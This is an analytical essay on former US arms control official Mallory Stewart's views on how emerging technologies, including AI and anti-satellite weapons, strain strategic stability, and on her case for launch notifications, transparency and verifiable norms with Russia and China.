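# Mallory Stewart on emerging technologies, strategic stability and risk reduction

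## Who Mallory Stewart is and why she says technology strains arms control

Mallory Stewart is an American lawyer and former official who ran the US State Department's arms control bureau from April 2022 to January 2025. Arms control means agreed limits or rules on weapons and military behaviour, from binding treaties to political commitments. Its best-known form is the treaty in which Washington and Moscow count each other's nuclear missiles. Stewart argues that newer technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI), fit badly into such treaties, so rival powers should start with the smaller steps of telling each other what they are doing, giving warning of missile tests and agreeing on what counts as responsible conduct.

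Stewart came to arms control through law. According to Sandia National Laboratories' biographical page *Mallory Stewart*, she joined the State Department's legal office in 2002 and worked there on sanctions, missile defence and space. In 2013 she was the lead lawyer on the US-Russian framework for eliminating Syria's chemical weapons. Technology became a formal part of her job in 2015, when she became a deputy assistant secretary covering emerging security challenges. After leaving in 2017, she managed nuclear security and nonproliferation work at Sandia, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories. She joined President Biden's National Security Council in January 2021 as senior director for arms control, and became assistant secretary fifteen months later. She is now executive vice president of the Council on Strategic Risks, a research organisation, and a non-resident fellow at Harvard's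 Belfer Center.

Most of her public statements on technology date from her time as assistant secretary, when she was setting out US government policy. Since 20 January 2025 she has spoken for herself. She spoke at Dartmouth College that February, in a discussion covered by the student newspaper The Dartmouth Review in *Nuclear Arms Control, AI, and Space*, and in November at a seminar announced in Boston University's *How to Achieve Arms Control* (2025). The seminar's premise was that the global political environment "no longer supports" arms control, which is more pessimistic than anything she conceded in office.

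### How a counting treaty works

The purpose of arms control between nuclear powers is strategic stability, a condition in which rivals have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for more weapons. Countries can pursue it by limiting the number of weapons or through risk reduction, which makes accidental or mistaken escalation less likely without necessarily cutting weapons. A confidence-building measure is a practical form of risk reduction that lowers suspicion by showing a rival what one is doing, such as giving advance notice of a missile test. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement.

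Unlike many specialists, Stewart does not separate arms control from risk reduction. In February 2023, the former State Department official Robert Einhorn asked her whether limits on weapons should now take second place to risk reduction, and she replied that she thinks of arms control broadly as risk reduction (Brookings Institution, *Russia Suspends Its Participation in New START*, transcript, 2023). By this definition, a hotline or a shared standard of conduct counts as arms control even if nobody gives up a weapon, which partly explains her disagreement with people who call arms control dead.

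New START, the US-Russian treaty of 2010, is the standard example of the older method. The parties first defined the weapons they would limit, which were intercontinental ballistic missiles, submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers, and then capped their numbers. *State Dept. official won't endorse unilateral U.S. commitment to New START* (Leone, 2022) gives the limits for each side as 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not. Each bomber counted as one warhead. The two sides exchanged data on their forces and regular notifications, and each could inspect the other's bases. A joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, handled complaints.

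One of those complaints concerned some heavy bombers and submarine launch tubes that the United States had converted so that they no longer fell under the caps. Russia doubted that the conversions were thorough. As Stewart explained at the Brookings Institution, the treaty gave Russia the right to check the conversions through inspections. For the submarine launchers, the two governments had also worked out a confidence-building measure that needed only a Russian inspection to settle the matter. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

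### Where new technology breaks the model

New START's method of counting weapons does not work for software. A missile silo is large and stays where it is, but a program that selects targets can run on one machine today and on a thousand tomorrow, so a cap on the number of copies would restrain nobody. Stewart approaches the problem through verification. In the 2023 speech, she said that many arms control arrangements depend on "being able to see and confirm" what is happening in the programmes they cover.

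Civilian and military uses also overlap. Christopher Ford, a senior State Department official in the first Trump administration, made this overlap central to his own account more than a year before Stewart took over the bureau. Ford (2020), in *Strategic Stability and the Global Race for Technology Leadership*, argued that prohibitions fall short when dual-use technology is everywhere and changing fast. Stewart gave an example at the Brookings Institution the month the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon. She said that weather forecasters often use the same high-altitude capacity as intelligence services, and that some of the operators are not states. She wanted to know who was flying what, and who was notifying whom, before settling on even a non-binding norm.

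Arms control is harder when a technology has two uses and no outward sign shows which one its owner intends. New START could cover heavy bombers, which can carry nuclear or conventional weapons, because converting a bomber leaves physical changes that an inspector can examine.

Stewart's most distinctive point in her diagnosis is the lack of agreed definitions, though others raised it before her. Ford had warned that any ban on an emerging technology would cover too much, too little, or both at once. At Brookings, Einhorn listed rapid change, verification and "even problems of definition" as obstacles to traditional treaties. Stewart agreed, but said that work on norms could settle the vocabulary for a later treaty. Fourteen months later, she raised the problem herself in an interview with the Arms Control Association's magazine. She told Kimball and Giacomo (2024), in *Engaging China and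 Russia on Arms Control*, that governments had no standard definition of AI as applied to its uses, and that a binding text might fix in place a situation "that evolves next week".

One answer to this last complaint, that technology changes faster than diplomats can negotiate, is that treaties can adapt. In *Assistant Secretary Mallory Stewart's Lecture*, given in South Africa, Stewart (2023) recalled that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added two families of Novichok nerve agents to its list of chemicals after the attempt to kill the Skripals in 2018. They did it as a technical change, without negotiating a new convention. But a list of chemicals is easy to extend because everyone agrees on what a chemical is. Negotiators would first have to agree on what counts as AI, so the lack of definitions is probably a bigger obstacle than the pace of change.

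The worry about speed in a crisis comes mainly from academic writers. Harold Trinkunas and Herbert Lin, two Stanford scholars who introduced a set of essays on the subject in the *Texas National Security Review*, argue that many new systems leave less time for a decision while increasing the flow of data. People under that pressure fall back on mental shortcuts. In *Introduction*, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) use an episode from the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis to show why a few extra minutes matter. A bear intruded on a military base near Duluth, Minnesota, and set off alarms across the region. At Volk airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm for the start of a war sounded by mistake, and an officer caught the error before nuclear-armed interceptors took off. An AI system that helps interpret warnings would have very few real nuclear crises to learn from, and it might be unable to explain its conclusion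 to the officer on duty.

Stewart talks far more about miscalculation in general than about minutes and data flows. The two concerns are related because a government that already knows a rival's test schedule has one less alarm to interpret.

### Her reply

Her first major speech as assistant secretary, a keynote at the Arms Control Association's annual meeting on 2 June 2022, dealt with Russia. In its newsletter, the Arms Control Association (2022) said only that she elaborated on the administration's approach, after a message in which Biden said the United States must keep engaging Russia on strategic stability. Leone, who covered her appearance for a trade newsletter, quoted nothing about emerging technology. He reported that she declined to promise that the United States would stay within New START's limits after the treaty ended, saying "we should keep all options open". She also said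 that in January 2022, a month before the invasion of Ukraine, US negotiators had gone through every article of Russia's proposed treaty, and that it was now hard to believe in Russian good faith. She defended the cancellation of a sea-launched nuclear cruise missile as a decision of the whole government.

Stewart made the argument more fully at the Brookings Institution on 27 February 2023, six days after Vladimir Putin announced the suspension of New START. She said that arms control tools are most valuable when miscalculation is most likely, and that if governments cannot manage nuclear risks, they will all face the consequences together. She accepted the logic of the common view that a time of war and broken commitments is the wrong time for arms control, since arms control needs partners and it is hard to hold talks with officials whose government is breaking its obligations.

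Stewart says the position is workable because governments have a range of tools, from crisis communications to confidence-building measures, norms and legally binding agreements. A government can use the first few with a rival it does not trust, or build norms with other countries while the rival stays away. In the speech, she cited two examples of this approach, a UN resolution against destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles and a US declaration on military AI. Beyond AI, she said her bureau was studying how quantum computing, geoengineering and deepfakes might affect strategic stability, but she did not explain how any of the three would do so. Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, and its inclusion shows how far the bureau's view of its subject had expanded beyond missiles.

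In the South African lecture, Stewart argued that declarations and resolutions make support for a norm visible, which helps governments coordinate and isolate those who flout it. The department as a whole took the same position. In a 2023 text for the Aspen Institute, Bonnie Jenkins, then the under secretary responsible for arms control, acknowledged "growing strain on the existing architecture" and described an updated toolkit as the response.

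Stewart's argument still has a gap, because the fact that arms control is most valuable when tensions are high does not mean it is most available then. In her Brookings speech, she made a much stronger case for its value than for its availability. She said history had repeatedly shown that value, but gave no example of rivals turning to arms control at the height of a crisis.

### How well the diagnosis holds up

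Daryl Press, a Dartmouth professor who spoke alongside Stewart in February 2025, went further than she did. According to The Dartmouth Review, he said deterrence now depends on technical factors that are increasingly hard to verify, and no longer on missile counts. He also said no theory yet explains how great powers could deter each other from using nuclear weapons during a conventional war in which each attacks the other's satellites from the start. Stewart added that risk reduction as a whole had become more complex.

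Trinkunas and Lin describe a mechanism that would explain Press's view. Dense sensor networks, AI to sift their data, and accurate conventional missiles might together find and destroy mobile launchers that once seemed safe. Cyberattacks might cut leaders off from their forces. An attacker might then hope to disarm a nuclear rival without using nuclear weapons, and expect the rival to hesitate to use them in response. The threatened state could prepare to launch on warning or delegate authority to commanders in the field, and either choice makes war by mistake more likely. A treaty that counts warheads addresses none of this. Transparency can't easily solve the problem either, because a state whose missiles survive by hiding has good reason not to reveal their locations, which are what a nervous rival would most like to know.

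Ford served a president of the other party and agreed with nearly all of the diagnosis, including the turn to norms of responsible behaviour, which suggests that it doesn't merely reflect one administration's outlook. His remedy differs because he reads China's intentions differently. He defines strategic stability as a condition in which no great power sees an advantage in using force directly against another, and a state that wants to overturn the existing order will not welcome that. So he wanted norms backed by penalties, as well as export controls and other measures to deny China advanced technology. Stewart's case rests on a shared interest in avoiding accidents. The two positions are compatible, since a state that wants to change the order may still want to avoid an accidental nuclear war, but Ford's gives much less reason to expect candour from Beijing.

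Some doubt that the technology matters so much. In the same set of essays, Tracy (2026), in *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use*, examined how new Russian precision weapons performed in Ukraine and found that results often differed from expectations. The journal's podcast with him, Texas National Security Review's *Beyond the Hype* (2026), describes the cases. Patriot air defences intercepted the Kinzhal and Tsirkon, missiles that Russia had promoted as hypersonic. The Oreshnik, an intermediate-range ballistic missile, caused alarm but soon came to seem normal. The effective weapon was a kit that turns bombs into glide bombs. Tracy blames forecasters' attraction to extreme scenarios, which he says professional incentives reinforce, and notes that few forecasters ever have to answer for these scenarios.

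His evidence is good on missiles in a conventional war, but it has little bearing on AI or cyberattacks in a confrontation between nuclear powers, which nobody has yet observed. If he is right that fear of a technology tends to exceed its performance, Stewart's remedy may hold up better than her diagnosis, because better information is the natural way to reduce exaggerated fear.

Trinkunas and Lin report that their contributors are pessimistic over the short to medium term, but they also give reasons for less pessimism. Satellites can give leaders more time to understand a crisis, and precise conventional weapons give them an alternative to nuclear ones. New technology has not so far contributed to nuclear escalation in Ukraine. They argue that leaders are short of time largely because of old hardware, since some states still rely on missiles in fixed silos that an enemy could destroy before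 launch. They also cite the political scientist Matthew Kroenig, who doubts that emerging technology will outweigh politics as a cause of nuclear war. Greitens (2026), in *The (Elusive) Search for Strategic Stability*, an essay in the same issue, attributes the pressure to a combination of technological and geopolitical change.

New START's history supports Kroenig. The missiles and bombers it covered could be counted as easily in 2023 as in 2010, and the inspection procedures were ready for use. Stewart says Russia stopped participating to gain leverage over US support for Ukraine. Technology did more to make the treaty hard to replace. Einhorn suggested to her at Brookings that even without the invasion the two governments would have disagreed about missile defences and long-range conventional precision weapons, and she agreed that "it was going to be a hard negotiation anyway".

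## Russia and China: transparency, notifications and talks

New START began to fail over inspections, more than three years before it expired. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Washington and Moscow agreed to pause inspections of each other's bases, and that understanding lapsed in June 2022. In August, Russia refused to let American inspectors return. The treaty's joint commission was due to meet in late November. Stewart said at the Brookings Institution that Moscow cancelled at the last minute, after the two sides had exchanged delegation lists and put every Russian complaint on the agenda. Putin announced the suspension of the treaty on 21 February 2023.

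Russian officials gave practical and political reasons. They said their inspectors could not properly travel to the United States, and they questioned the converted bombers and submarine launch tubes. They also said the security environment had changed since 2010 and business as usual was impossible while the West sought Russia's strategic defeat. Putin cited the nuclear weapons of America's allies and objected that inspections might yield information useful to Ukraine.

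Stewart replied that no visa rule, flight ban or sanction kept Russian inspectors away, and that the allies already had their weapons when Russia signed the treaty in 2010 and when it agreed to the extension in 2021. Those answers are hard to fault, but the objection about Ukraine is more serious, because Russia was using a bomber base covered by the treaty to attack Ukraine while the United States, which would inspect the base, was arming Ukraine. Stewart said that anyone could learn from the news where the attacks came from and that the treaty had provisions for concerns about a particular site, but Russia had closed every site to inspectors.

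Russia suspended the treaty only in part. It promised to stay within the treaty's numerical limits and to keep announcing missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, but it stopped the inspections and, soon afterwards, the data exchanges and routine notifications. At Brookings, Stewart would not say whether the United States would keep sending its own. The United States stopped in June 2023 as a countermeasure, withholding some information to put pressure on Russia even though it had called transparency stabilising.

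Inspections mattered most for counting warheads, because satellites can count silos and bombers but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone. In April 2024, Stewart told Kimball and Giacomo that US intelligence believed Russia had not exceeded the caps at the end of 2023, but that Washington could not be as confident in such findings without the treaty's procedures. She expected the same problem after February 2026, "only worse", with no guardrails and the danger of "an unbridled, unconstrained nuclear arms race".

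By then the United States had dropped a condition for talks. In February 2023, Stewart had insisted that Russia return to compliance before any discussion of a successor treaty. That June, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, offered talks to Russia and China without preconditions, and in September Washington sent Moscow a diplomatic note suggesting ways forward after New START. Russia rejected it three months later, citing US support for Ukraine. Stewart still kept the offer open. In July 2024, TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported her saying that Washington was ready to discuss even the missiles it planned to station in Germany, to which Moscow strongly objected.

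The defence analyst Mark Schneider argued in February 2026 that Russian violations make such agreements worthless. Stewart's answer, borrowed from Sullivan, was that "engagement without preconditions doesn't mean engagement without accountability". In practice, accountability meant publishing the violations and asking other governments to press Russia, a mild penalty for a state already under heavy sanctions. But "worthless" goes too far, because Russia kept to the limits on weapons, as far as US intelligence could tell, even while it broke the rules on inspections and meetings. Those violations made it harder to verify that Russia was keeping to the limits, and a future agreement that relied on inspections would be vulnerable to the same problem.

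### What a launch notification does

The 1988 agreement requires much less of its parties than New START did. A government planning to test an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile must notify the other at least 24 hours in advance. The notice goes through the permanently staffed Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, and gives the planned date, the launch area and the coordinates of the area where the warheads should land. It remains valid for four days, so a short delay for bad weather requires no second notice. For a launch from a submarine, the sender names only a sea or a quarter of an ocean, which conceals the submarine's position.

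Suppose Russia plans to fire a missile from Plesetsk, in its north-west, to the Kura test range on the Kamchatka peninsula. American satellites detect the rocket's heat soon after launch. Without advance notice, the officers on duty know that a large missile has left a Russian base, but for the first minutes they can't be sure where it is going. If Russia has notified them, they can check the launch site and date against the notice, then check that the missile's path leads to Kamchatka. If everything matches, they are watching a test. They would immediately notice a second missile or a path towards North America.

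The officers don't have to trust Russia for the notices to work, because they check each one against data from their own sensors. A false notice could disguise the launch of one missile, but one missile could not disarm the United States, so an attacker would gain very little from the deception.

A launch notice helps only if it reaches the radar crews. In January 1995, Norway told Russia in advance about a scientific rocket, but the warning did not get through to Russian crews, and their alert went up to President Yeltsin. The agreement also covers only ballistic missiles, not cruise missiles or Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered underwater drone, so it does not require notice before tests of some of the new weapons that worry Stewart.

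### One round of talks with China

China has had its own launch-notification agreement with Russia since 2009. Stewart wanted a similar one between China and the United States, and told Kimball and Giacomo that this was about as minimal a proposal as Washington could make.

Stewart presented risk-reduction proposals on 6 November 2023, when she met Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, at the State Department. It was the first such round in several years. She brought officials from several US agencies to answer technical questions, and thought the Chinese side had done this only "to a certain degree". Both sides asked questions, but the Chinese delegation could not answer many of the American ones and made no proposals of its own. Stewart still called the meeting constructive.

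In February 2024, Sun instead proposed a no-first-use agreement, under which each nuclear power would promise never to use nuclear weapons unless someone had used them against it. China has made that promise unilaterally since 1964. Stewart asked how it fitted with China's rapid build-up. She also asked about launch on warning, the ability to fire after detecting incoming missiles but before they land. She said China had stated in 2019 that it did not need this ability and that having it would be inconsistent with no first use.

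Kimball and Giacomo pressed Stewart on whether China's no-first-use proposal was a sign of interest, if China saw no first use as risk reduction. She said she would gladly discuss it, provided that launch notifications and the other American proposals were discussed too.

Her questions were reasonable, though a larger arsenal does not by itself show that China's pledge is false. A state that means to strike second needs enough weapons that some survive a first strike. Jon Wolfsthal, a former Obama official who spoke alongside Stewart at the Cato Institute in June 2026, thinks China is expanding its arsenal so that it can retaliate, and so that the United States can neither attack nor coerce it. Launch on warning is more awkward for China because China itself called it inconsistent with the pledge in 2019, if Stewart reports its statement correctly.

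The proposal also poses a problem for Washington that Stewart did not raise in the interview. The United States promises to defend allies who have no nuclear weapons, partly so that they will not build any. Austin Long, an MIT scholar on the same Cato panel, warned that rivals might feel free to start a conventional war if they believed the United States would never use nuclear weapons first. It isn't surprising that neither side treated the two requests as a fair exchange, since Stewart was asking China for a day's notice of a missile test and Sun, if Long is right, was asking for something on which American alliances partly depend.

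Biden and Xi Jinping discussed further talks in a phone call in spring 2024, but that July China's foreign ministry announced that China had suspended arms control consultations with the United States, and blamed US arms sales to Taiwan. On 25 September, China fired an intercontinental missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific. A Pentagon spokeswoman confirmed that the United States had received some advance notice and called it a step in the right direction.

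China had thus voluntarily given, once, roughly the kind of notice it had declined to commit to giving regularly. A single notice is useful on the day of the test, but a standing agreement is more useful because if a government always announces its tests, an unannounced launch means something is wrong. China tested another missile in the Pacific in July 2026, its third there since the 1980s. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) treats that test as a sign of continuing uncertainty about why China is expanding its forces.

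### Does openness stabilise?

Stewart told Kimball and Giacomo that the two governments disagree over basic concepts, chiefly transparency. "We see transparency as stabilizing," she said, especially between governments that trust each other less than before. When a government explains nothing, military planners on the other side have to prepare for the worst, and their preparations alarm the first government.

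American officials' later statements offer some evidence for this. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) quotes Thomas DiNanno, the Trump administration's under secretary for arms control, on the "breakout growth" of China's stockpile. In the same speech, DiNanno said the United States could draw on its reserve nuclear weapons to deal with the new security environment. If China's aims are more limited than Washington fears, its secrecy is strengthening the case for a larger American force.

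Chinese officials and scholars answer that openness can expose a smaller force, and that the two sides should settle their intentions first. If a country with missiles on 100 mobile launchers declares the total and an enemy has found 95, the enemy knows that five are left and may judge that its missile defences can cope with them. If the total is secret, the enemy cannot know whether five launchers are left or fifty, and this doubt may prevent an attack. The United States has about 3,700 warheads, many of them on submarines at sea, so it gives up much less by publishing a figure than China would. On this view, it makes sense for the stronger power to begin by promising not to strike first.

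China's argument from weakness is a good reason not to declare the numbers and locations of its weapons. It is a poor argument against launch notifications, which reveal neither, and China's agreement with Russia suggests that Beijing knows this. Its refusal to make the same arrangement with Washington is probably more political than military. The timing of the 2024 suspension of talks also suggests a political motive, since arms sales to Taiwan don't affect whether a missile test might look like an attack. The argument from weakness will also weaken as China's arsenal grows.

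Stewart asked how a country can have a no-first-use policy "if you just declare it". Nobody can verify a promise about intentions, and a government could abandon it within minutes in a crisis. China could fairly reply that the same is true of American assurances. Still, an agreement on observable conduct gives each side more evidence of the other's intentions than a declaration does.

Long's remarks at Cato raise a different doubt about transparency. He said rivals' unease about American capabilities did not trouble him, and called it "a positive good for deterrence". He spoke of an "optimum instability", in which a rival is too uneasy to start a crisis but not so frightened that it would strike early if one began. Stewart treats misunderstanding as a danger to everyone, but if Long is right, a government may prefer to leave its rivals uncertain about some things.

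Stewart's own example shows that explaining a policy may not reassure a rival. By June 2026 she was chief executive of the Council on Strategic Risks and speaking for herself. She told the Cato audience that Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, would be a perfect subject for talks with Russia and China. She said Washington could explain why it thought the shield necessary, pointing to Russia's new weapons and China's build-up, without agreeing to restrict itself. Wolfsthal, though, expected the shield to persuade Chinese planners that the force they are building may not be large enough. Explaining American motives would not change that calculation. Openness calms a rival only if the truth is less threatening than what the rival had assumed, and that may not be the case for a system designed to stop the rival's missiles.

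She also pointed out that the governments use the word "modernisation" differently. She said the United States uses it to mean keeping an existing arsenal safe, secure and effective, while China applies it to a large increase in its arsenal and Russia to entirely new kinds of weapon. Talks about doctrine could at least clear up that sort of confusion without requiring anyone to reveal where a launcher is.

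### After New START

In September 2025, Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep to New START's central limits informally for a year after it expired. Trump called this a good idea but sent no formal reply, and the treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026. The two sides had reportedly discussed a six-month understanding at talks in Abu Dhabi. A Kremlin spokesman confirmed this, but American officials did not. Trump said he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty. A few days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would observe the old limits as long as the United States did.

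Putin's offer would have preserved the limits without restoring inspections, a weakness that Stewart's 2024 warning helps to explain. But refusing it also carried a risk. Liang reports that Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiations on New START, told a Senate committee that if the United States ignored the offer and began to expand its nuclear forces, Russia could move ahead in a race to load extra warheads onto its missiles. Satellites are worst at detecting that kind of expansion.

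The Trump administration says New START covered too little. DiNanno wants an agreement that covers all Russian nuclear weapons, including shorter-range ones, where Russia has a large lead, and that addresses China's nuclear buildup. The Biden administration had also wanted to address the shorter-range weapons. Another US official, Christopher Yeaw, said in February that Washington had proposed multilateral strategic stability talks, although Trump had said a month earlier that he would make a deal with Russia alone. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, replied that his country would not join disarmament negotiations "at this stage". He said the United States and Russia must cut first, and urged Washington to accept Putin's offer.

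The United States, Russia and China have held talks on nuclear matters since 2010 through the P5, which also includes France and the United Kingdom. These are the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. While in office, Stewart valued the meetings of P5 experts as a place to explain doctrine. She was encouraged in 2024 that they continued with Russia in the chair, though she wanted more substance from them. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, writes in Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the process has produced no tangible results on arms control or disarmament. The treaty's 2026 review conference also ended without an agreed document.

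At Cato in June, Stewart said that Washington had lost sight of risk reduction as part of deterrence and had lost its appreciation of diplomacy and international law. An audience member said that the Cold War's single red telephone might now need twenty colours. Stewart agreed that more nuclear rivals meant a greater need for communication, but said that communication would not solve the problem.

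Five months later the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers met in Shenzhen. Their joint declaration of 19 November, which Xinhua published as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted that the leaders set no timetable and announced no arms control negotiations. Before the summit, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a report of talks on restricting AI in nuclear arsenals, but the declaration does not mention AI.

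Kimball calls the result useful but far too little. In 2022, the P5 made the same statement about nuclear war and went further by naming a world without nuclear weapons as their goal. He wants all five to freeze the size of their nuclear forces while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START.

According to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026), the day after the summit Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov saw no grounds for saying that formal arms control talks would begin, either with the United States alone or with China as well. He said the leaders' meeting might bring a detailed discussion closer. He also said it would be rash to treat security as a matter of nuclear weapons alone when new kinds of weapon are appearing. Stewart agrees about the new weapons, but Ryabkov gave no sign of wanting the small steps she recommends.

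The Shenzhen promise is nevertheless closer to her approach than to Kimball's, since it puts risk reduction first and leaves numbers for later. Unofficial contacts have done some of the preparation. In November, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) took former senior US officials to Beijing to discuss with Chinese counterparts how to prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use. A launch-notification agreement between Washington and Beijing would be an easy first test of the official dialogue. Russia already has such an agreement with each of them, so this is the only one missing among the three countries.

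## Space: choosing rules that can be verified

A launch notice is useful because the country that receives it can check it against its own sensors. Stewart holds binding rules for space to a similar standard. In April 2024 she told Kimball and Giacomo that the United States did not oppose legally binding agreements, but that governments first had to work out what was "possible, verifiable, and achievable". In practice, the parties must agree on what the words of a rule mean and have some way of telling whether everyone is keeping it.

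She has used this test mainly against a treaty that Russia and China have promoted for years, which would ban placing weapons in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction there, but not conventional ones.

Stewart objects that governments don't agree on what counts as a weapon in space. In *Space security governance*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Raju (2026) gives the example of a spacecraft with a robotic arm. Its owner may have built it to remove debris, but the same arm could damage a rival's satellite. A ban on everything capable of harm would cover many peaceful spacecraft. If the ban covered only things intended as weapons, inspectors would have to know the owner's intentions, and the draft provides for no inspectors.

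The treaty also wouldn't cover ground-based weapons, so Russia could sign it and keep its anti-satellite lasers. At a Center for Strategic and International Studies event, published as *The Nuclear Option* (2024), Stewart pointed out that Russian leaders had boasted of lasers that could dazzle satellites 1,500 kilometres up.

She sometimes overstates the point about definitions. In 2024 she said that the draft did not define a weapon. In a 2026 podcast, the Ralph Bunche Institute's *Are we entering an arms race in outer space?*, she spoke of a "limited definition", which is more accurate. The 2014 version does contain a definition, covering objects produced or converted to damage things in space, in the air or on Earth, but it still depends on what the builder intended.

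Russia and China defend the draft as a way to stop an arms race in orbit before it starts, since governments find it easier to give up weapons that nobody has deployed. The draft would also prohibit the use or threat of force against satellites, so a country that fired a ground-based laser at another's satellite would break the treaty, even though it could lawfully own the laser. Stewart answers that the UN Charter already deals with the use of force. The draft leaves verification to a possible later protocol. It has a good precedent in the Outer Space Treaty, which has no verification system either and which Stewart calls the backbone of space law. If she applied her test strictly, she would have to reject the treaty she most wants to protect. The Outer Space Treaty has lasted partly because everyone knows what a nuclear weapon is, so the lack of a definition seems a better objection to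 the Russian-Chinese draft than the lack of verification.

Her objection was also US policy before and after her time in office. Raju reports that the United States voted against the UN's annual resolution on preventing an arms race in outer space in 2018 and 2025, both times under Trump, because the resolution mentioned the draft. In 2025, only Israel joined the United States in voting against it. Stewart, speaking for herself, repeated the warning at a US Space Command legal conference in February 2025. The abstract of that speech (Stewart 2025, in *Enabling the Decisive Advantage*) adds that a poorly defined ban on all "weapons" in space could undermine existing treaties.

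### A rule about one kind of test

The alternative she backed in office covers only destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite tests, in which a country fires a missile from Earth and destroys a satellite, leaving fragments in orbit. Russia did this to one of its own old satellites on 15 November 2021, creating at least 1,500 trackable pieces, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022). On 18 April 2022 the Biden administration promised that the United States would not conduct such tests and invited other countries to make the same promise.

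Such a test is very hard to hide. Early-warning satellites detect the launch and its location, as they do in an ordinary missile test. Other governments and companies already track the target's predictable orbit, so they notice when it breaks up. Radars then pick up the fragments, and analysts trace their orbits back to the place and time of the collision, which they can compare with the missile's path. Verification doesn't require entering a military base or guessing at anyone's intentions. The Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral*, published in 2023, called destructive tests relatively easy to define and attribute, and recommended a treaty against them.

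The debris also makes the test a problem for everyone. China destroyed a satellite in 2007 at an altitude of about 865 kilometres, where there is almost no air to slow the fragments. The Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* records that more than 2,500 of the 3,500 trackable pieces were still in orbit eighteen years later. The same organisation's annual survey, *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (2026), counts 2,773 pieces still in orbit from all American, Russian, Chinese and Indian tests, so the 2007 test probably accounts for about nine-tenths of them.

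A ban on possessing anti-satellite missiles would also cover much of missile defence, which neither Washington nor its rivals are likely to give up, because nearly the same missile can shoot down satellites and warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* explains that an interceptor able to carry its payload 2,000 kilometres across the Earth could lift it to an altitude of about 1,000 kilometres. A satellite is often an easier target than a warhead, since its path is known in advance and it rarely comes with decoys. A ban on destructive tests leaves missile defences alone, but it also requires states to give up very little. The essay argues that the United States is unlikely to have pledged not to conduct such tests if it had doubted its ability to attack satellites in wartime.

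In December 2022 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution against these tests, with 155 countries in favour, nine against and nine abstaining. Of the four countries that have destroyed satellites in this way, the United States voted in favour, Russia and China voted against, and India abstained. Stewart told Kimball and Giacomo in April 2024 that 37 countries had gone further, with a national statement or legislation. In 2025 the Secure World Foundation counted the United States and 37 others, so the number has barely changed.

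She hoped that national laws would make a treaty easier to reach. But by her own standard, this rule is ready for a treaty, because its terms are clear and a breach would be visible to much of the world. The obstacle is that the other three countries that have done such tests have not agreed to the rule.

In the 2026 podcast, Stewart called it a good sign that nobody had carried out a destructive test since the resolution, whereas Russia's test in 2021 had come only two years after India's in 2019. The norm may be working, but a few years without a test are weak evidence of that. Before India's test, no country had destroyed a satellite with a missile since the United States did so in 2008, a gap of eleven years with no resolution in place.

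The pledge also leaves most threats to satellites untouched, because it covers only destructive tests of direct-ascent missiles. A country may keep these missiles and practise with them, provided it hits nothing. Before November 2021 Russia had been firing its Nudol system at empty points in space, and SpacePolicyOnline's *UK and South Korea Join Pledge Against Destructive ASAT Tests* notes that the American pledge would still allow this. In CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026), Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation lists four other means of attack: weapons that approach from orbit, electronic warfare, directed energy such as lasers, and cyber operations.

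Most actual attacks are of the other kinds. Samson recalled at the Arms Control Association's *50th Anniversary Annual Meeting* (2022) that a cyberattack had struck satellite terminals on the ground as Russia invaded Ukraine. Thirteen countries have or are developing ways to attack satellites, and jamming of navigation signals is now rampant, according to Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026). Jamming leaves no debris and stops when the operator turns off the transmitter, so a rule against it would be much harder to check and agree on.

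In the Ralph Bunche Institute podcast, Stewart also suggested limiting how closely satellites may approach one another and putting beacons on commercial satellites. A distance limit would fit her test well, because observers can measure distance without knowing why a satellite has come close. It would also fill a gap in international law, which, Raju points out, has no explicit rule obliging a country to give notice of a close approach or to keep its distance. In March 2025 American officials accused China of practising "dogfighting" in space when it had only been manoeuvring five of its own spacecraft around each other.

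### A nuclear weapon in orbit

In February 2024 the Biden administration warned that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon that could carry a nuclear device. That May, the host at CSIS suggested that Russia might already have put one in orbit, and Stewart said it had not. Russia did have an unusual satellite in orbit, which it said was a scientific mission to test electronics under radiation. Stewart said that no other spacecraft used the satellite's orbital region, where radiation was higher than in normal low orbits but not high enough for the accelerated testing Russia described. Her account made Russia's explanation doubtful, but it did not prove that Russia was building a bomb.

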